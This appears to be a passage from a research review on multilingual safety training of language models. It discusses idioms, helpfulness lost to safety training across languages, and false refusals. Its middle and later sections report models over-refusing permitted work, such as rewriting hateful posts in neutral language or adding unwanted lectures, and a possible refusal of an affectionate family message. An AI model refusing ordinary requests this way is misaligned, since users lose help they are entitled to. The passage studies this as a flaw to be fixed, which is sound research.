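Suppose a model hasn't learned that frying someone's squid means firing them. In self-distillation, a literal translation would give the teacher the same remark about squid in two languages, so the teacher would be unlikely to refuse. A good translator would write "fire her" instead. The teacher could then recognise the discrimination and the student could learn to refuse, but the translator would have supplied the meaning, and only for that idiom. The student might also just learn to associate squid with refusing, much as Kim and Kim's models did with "shoot".

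Weight editing runs into a mathematical limit. If the model's activity is identical for the squid letter and a squid recipe, any edit changes the neurons' response to both by the same amount, *c*. The letter needs a change of *d* to match the English pattern, and the recipe needs none. With one example of each, and ignoring the small λ term, the best edit minimises:

$$(c - d)^2 + \gamma c^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad c = \frac{d}{1+\gamma}$$

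With γ at 1, the letter gets half the correction it needs, and the recipe gets the same push towards refusal when it needs none. Changing γ reduces one error only by increasing the other. In practice the model's activity would differ a little between the two, but the less the model understands the idiom, the smaller that difference would be.

Layer swapping has a slight advantage here because its target-language examples might happen to teach some idioms. With the other methods, developers would have to add text that explains or uses the expressions. This is consistent with earlier work on figurative language, in which unfamiliar concepts usually caused larger losses in performance than the unfamiliar language did.

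Training is more likely to help with idioms that a model already knows. The strongest models understand most common idioms, and training could strengthen the link between an idiom's meaning and a refusal. Self-distillation could be adapted for this by giving the teacher an explanation of the idiom along with the translation, but none of these studies tried it.

### Do some languages lose more than others?

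Safety training can also make answers to harmless requests less helpful. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tests this by comparing four released models with abliterated copies, which seldom refuse. Both versions answered harmless requests that sound harmful, in English and in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai translations. Another model judged which answer in each pair was more helpful. The paper measures the loss of helpfulness as the share of comparisons that the abliterated copy won.

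Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B lost more helpfulness in the other languages than in English, while Llama 3.3 70B had smaller differences. Several languages had both less protection from harmful answers and a greater loss of helpfulness.

Refusals explained most of the pattern on the hardest requests. On the other two sets, the released models often answered but left out practical detail or covered less of the question, which a count of refusals would miss. The judge was reasonably reliable, since it agreed with a native speaker of English, Chinese or Korean on the winner in 88% to 93% of the comparisons that neither called a tie.

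Qwen3 32B showed the opposite pattern. Its abliterated copy won 57% of comparisons in English but an average of 48% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Yoon and colleagues attribute the smaller downside outside English to safety training that often fails to take effect there, which also leaves users less protected.

They then trained Qwen3 8B's base model in two ways to check that abliteration hadn't created the pattern. Both versions learned from the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One also got 20,000 ordinary instructions, and the other got 20,000 English safety examples. The version without safety training won 58% of comparisons in English and 42% in the other four languages. The judge could also call a tie, so 42% doesn't necessarily mean that safety training made answers worse overall.

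This result doesn't fit the paper's broad claim that safety training consistently has worse side effects for people who use other languages. In the one experiment where the researchers controlled the training data, the side effects were worst in English. The side effects of English safety training, like its benefits, may carry over only partly to other languages. The developers of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 emphasise multilingual safety training, which could have spread the side effects across more languages, but their training data isn't public.

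### Refusing to clean up hate speech

Some requests contain harmful text but have a harmless purpose. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts in neutral language. Refusal rates for English posts ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and dataset. These rates include replies that rewrote the post but added an unwanted lecture.

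Im and colleagues compared how often each subject appeared among the refused posts and among all posts:

$$\text{bias ratio} = \frac{\text{share of refused posts about the subject}}{\text{share of all posts about the subject}}$$

The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideologies, but 0.81 for gender and sex. Models were therefore least willing to help with some of the subjects that vary most between cultures. Swear words can't be the only trigger, because only about a fifth of the refused posts in one dataset contained any.

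Refusals were less common in most of the five other languages tested (French, Spanish, German, Chinese and Korean). The posts came from different datasets, so they may have differed in more than language. A translation experiment is better evidence that the language itself matters. When the researchers translated English posts into Chinese, had them rewritten in Chinese and translated the results back, refusals fell from 11.8% to 1.1%.

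Courts have a similar problem, because their staff may need a model to translate or summarise violent material. The earlier tests of legal prompts showed that mentioning a court can make a model refuse more, so giving a professional reason doesn't necessarily help.

### Innocent talk of death

Many languages use death and violence in harmless figures of speech. In Levantine Arabic, *to'oborni* ("may you bury me") is an endearment that expresses the hope of dying before a loved one. A Korean speaker who says they are "hungry enough to die" is probably just very hungry. None of these studies tested how safety training affects such expressions, so any effect has to be inferred.

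The results for hate speech suggest that a model's response can depend on the text in a request rather than on what the user wants done with it. If so, someone who asks for a translation of a grandmother's affectionate message might get a refusal or advice about suicide. The risk is probably greatest when a model can interpret the individual words but not the expression as a whole. Strong models may do better with common idioms, since Gemini tended to choose the figurative meaning even when the literal one was right.

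Training on more plain requests about violence, translated into more languages, could make this problem worse by linking more words to refusal. Training on harmless requests that use the same expressions should help, as Karne's matched examples did for indirect wording in English. MSafeTemp's harmless requests keep the template but replace the words that made it harmful, so they only partly do this. The training data also needs ordinary family messages that contain "may you bury me", with a translation as the right response.
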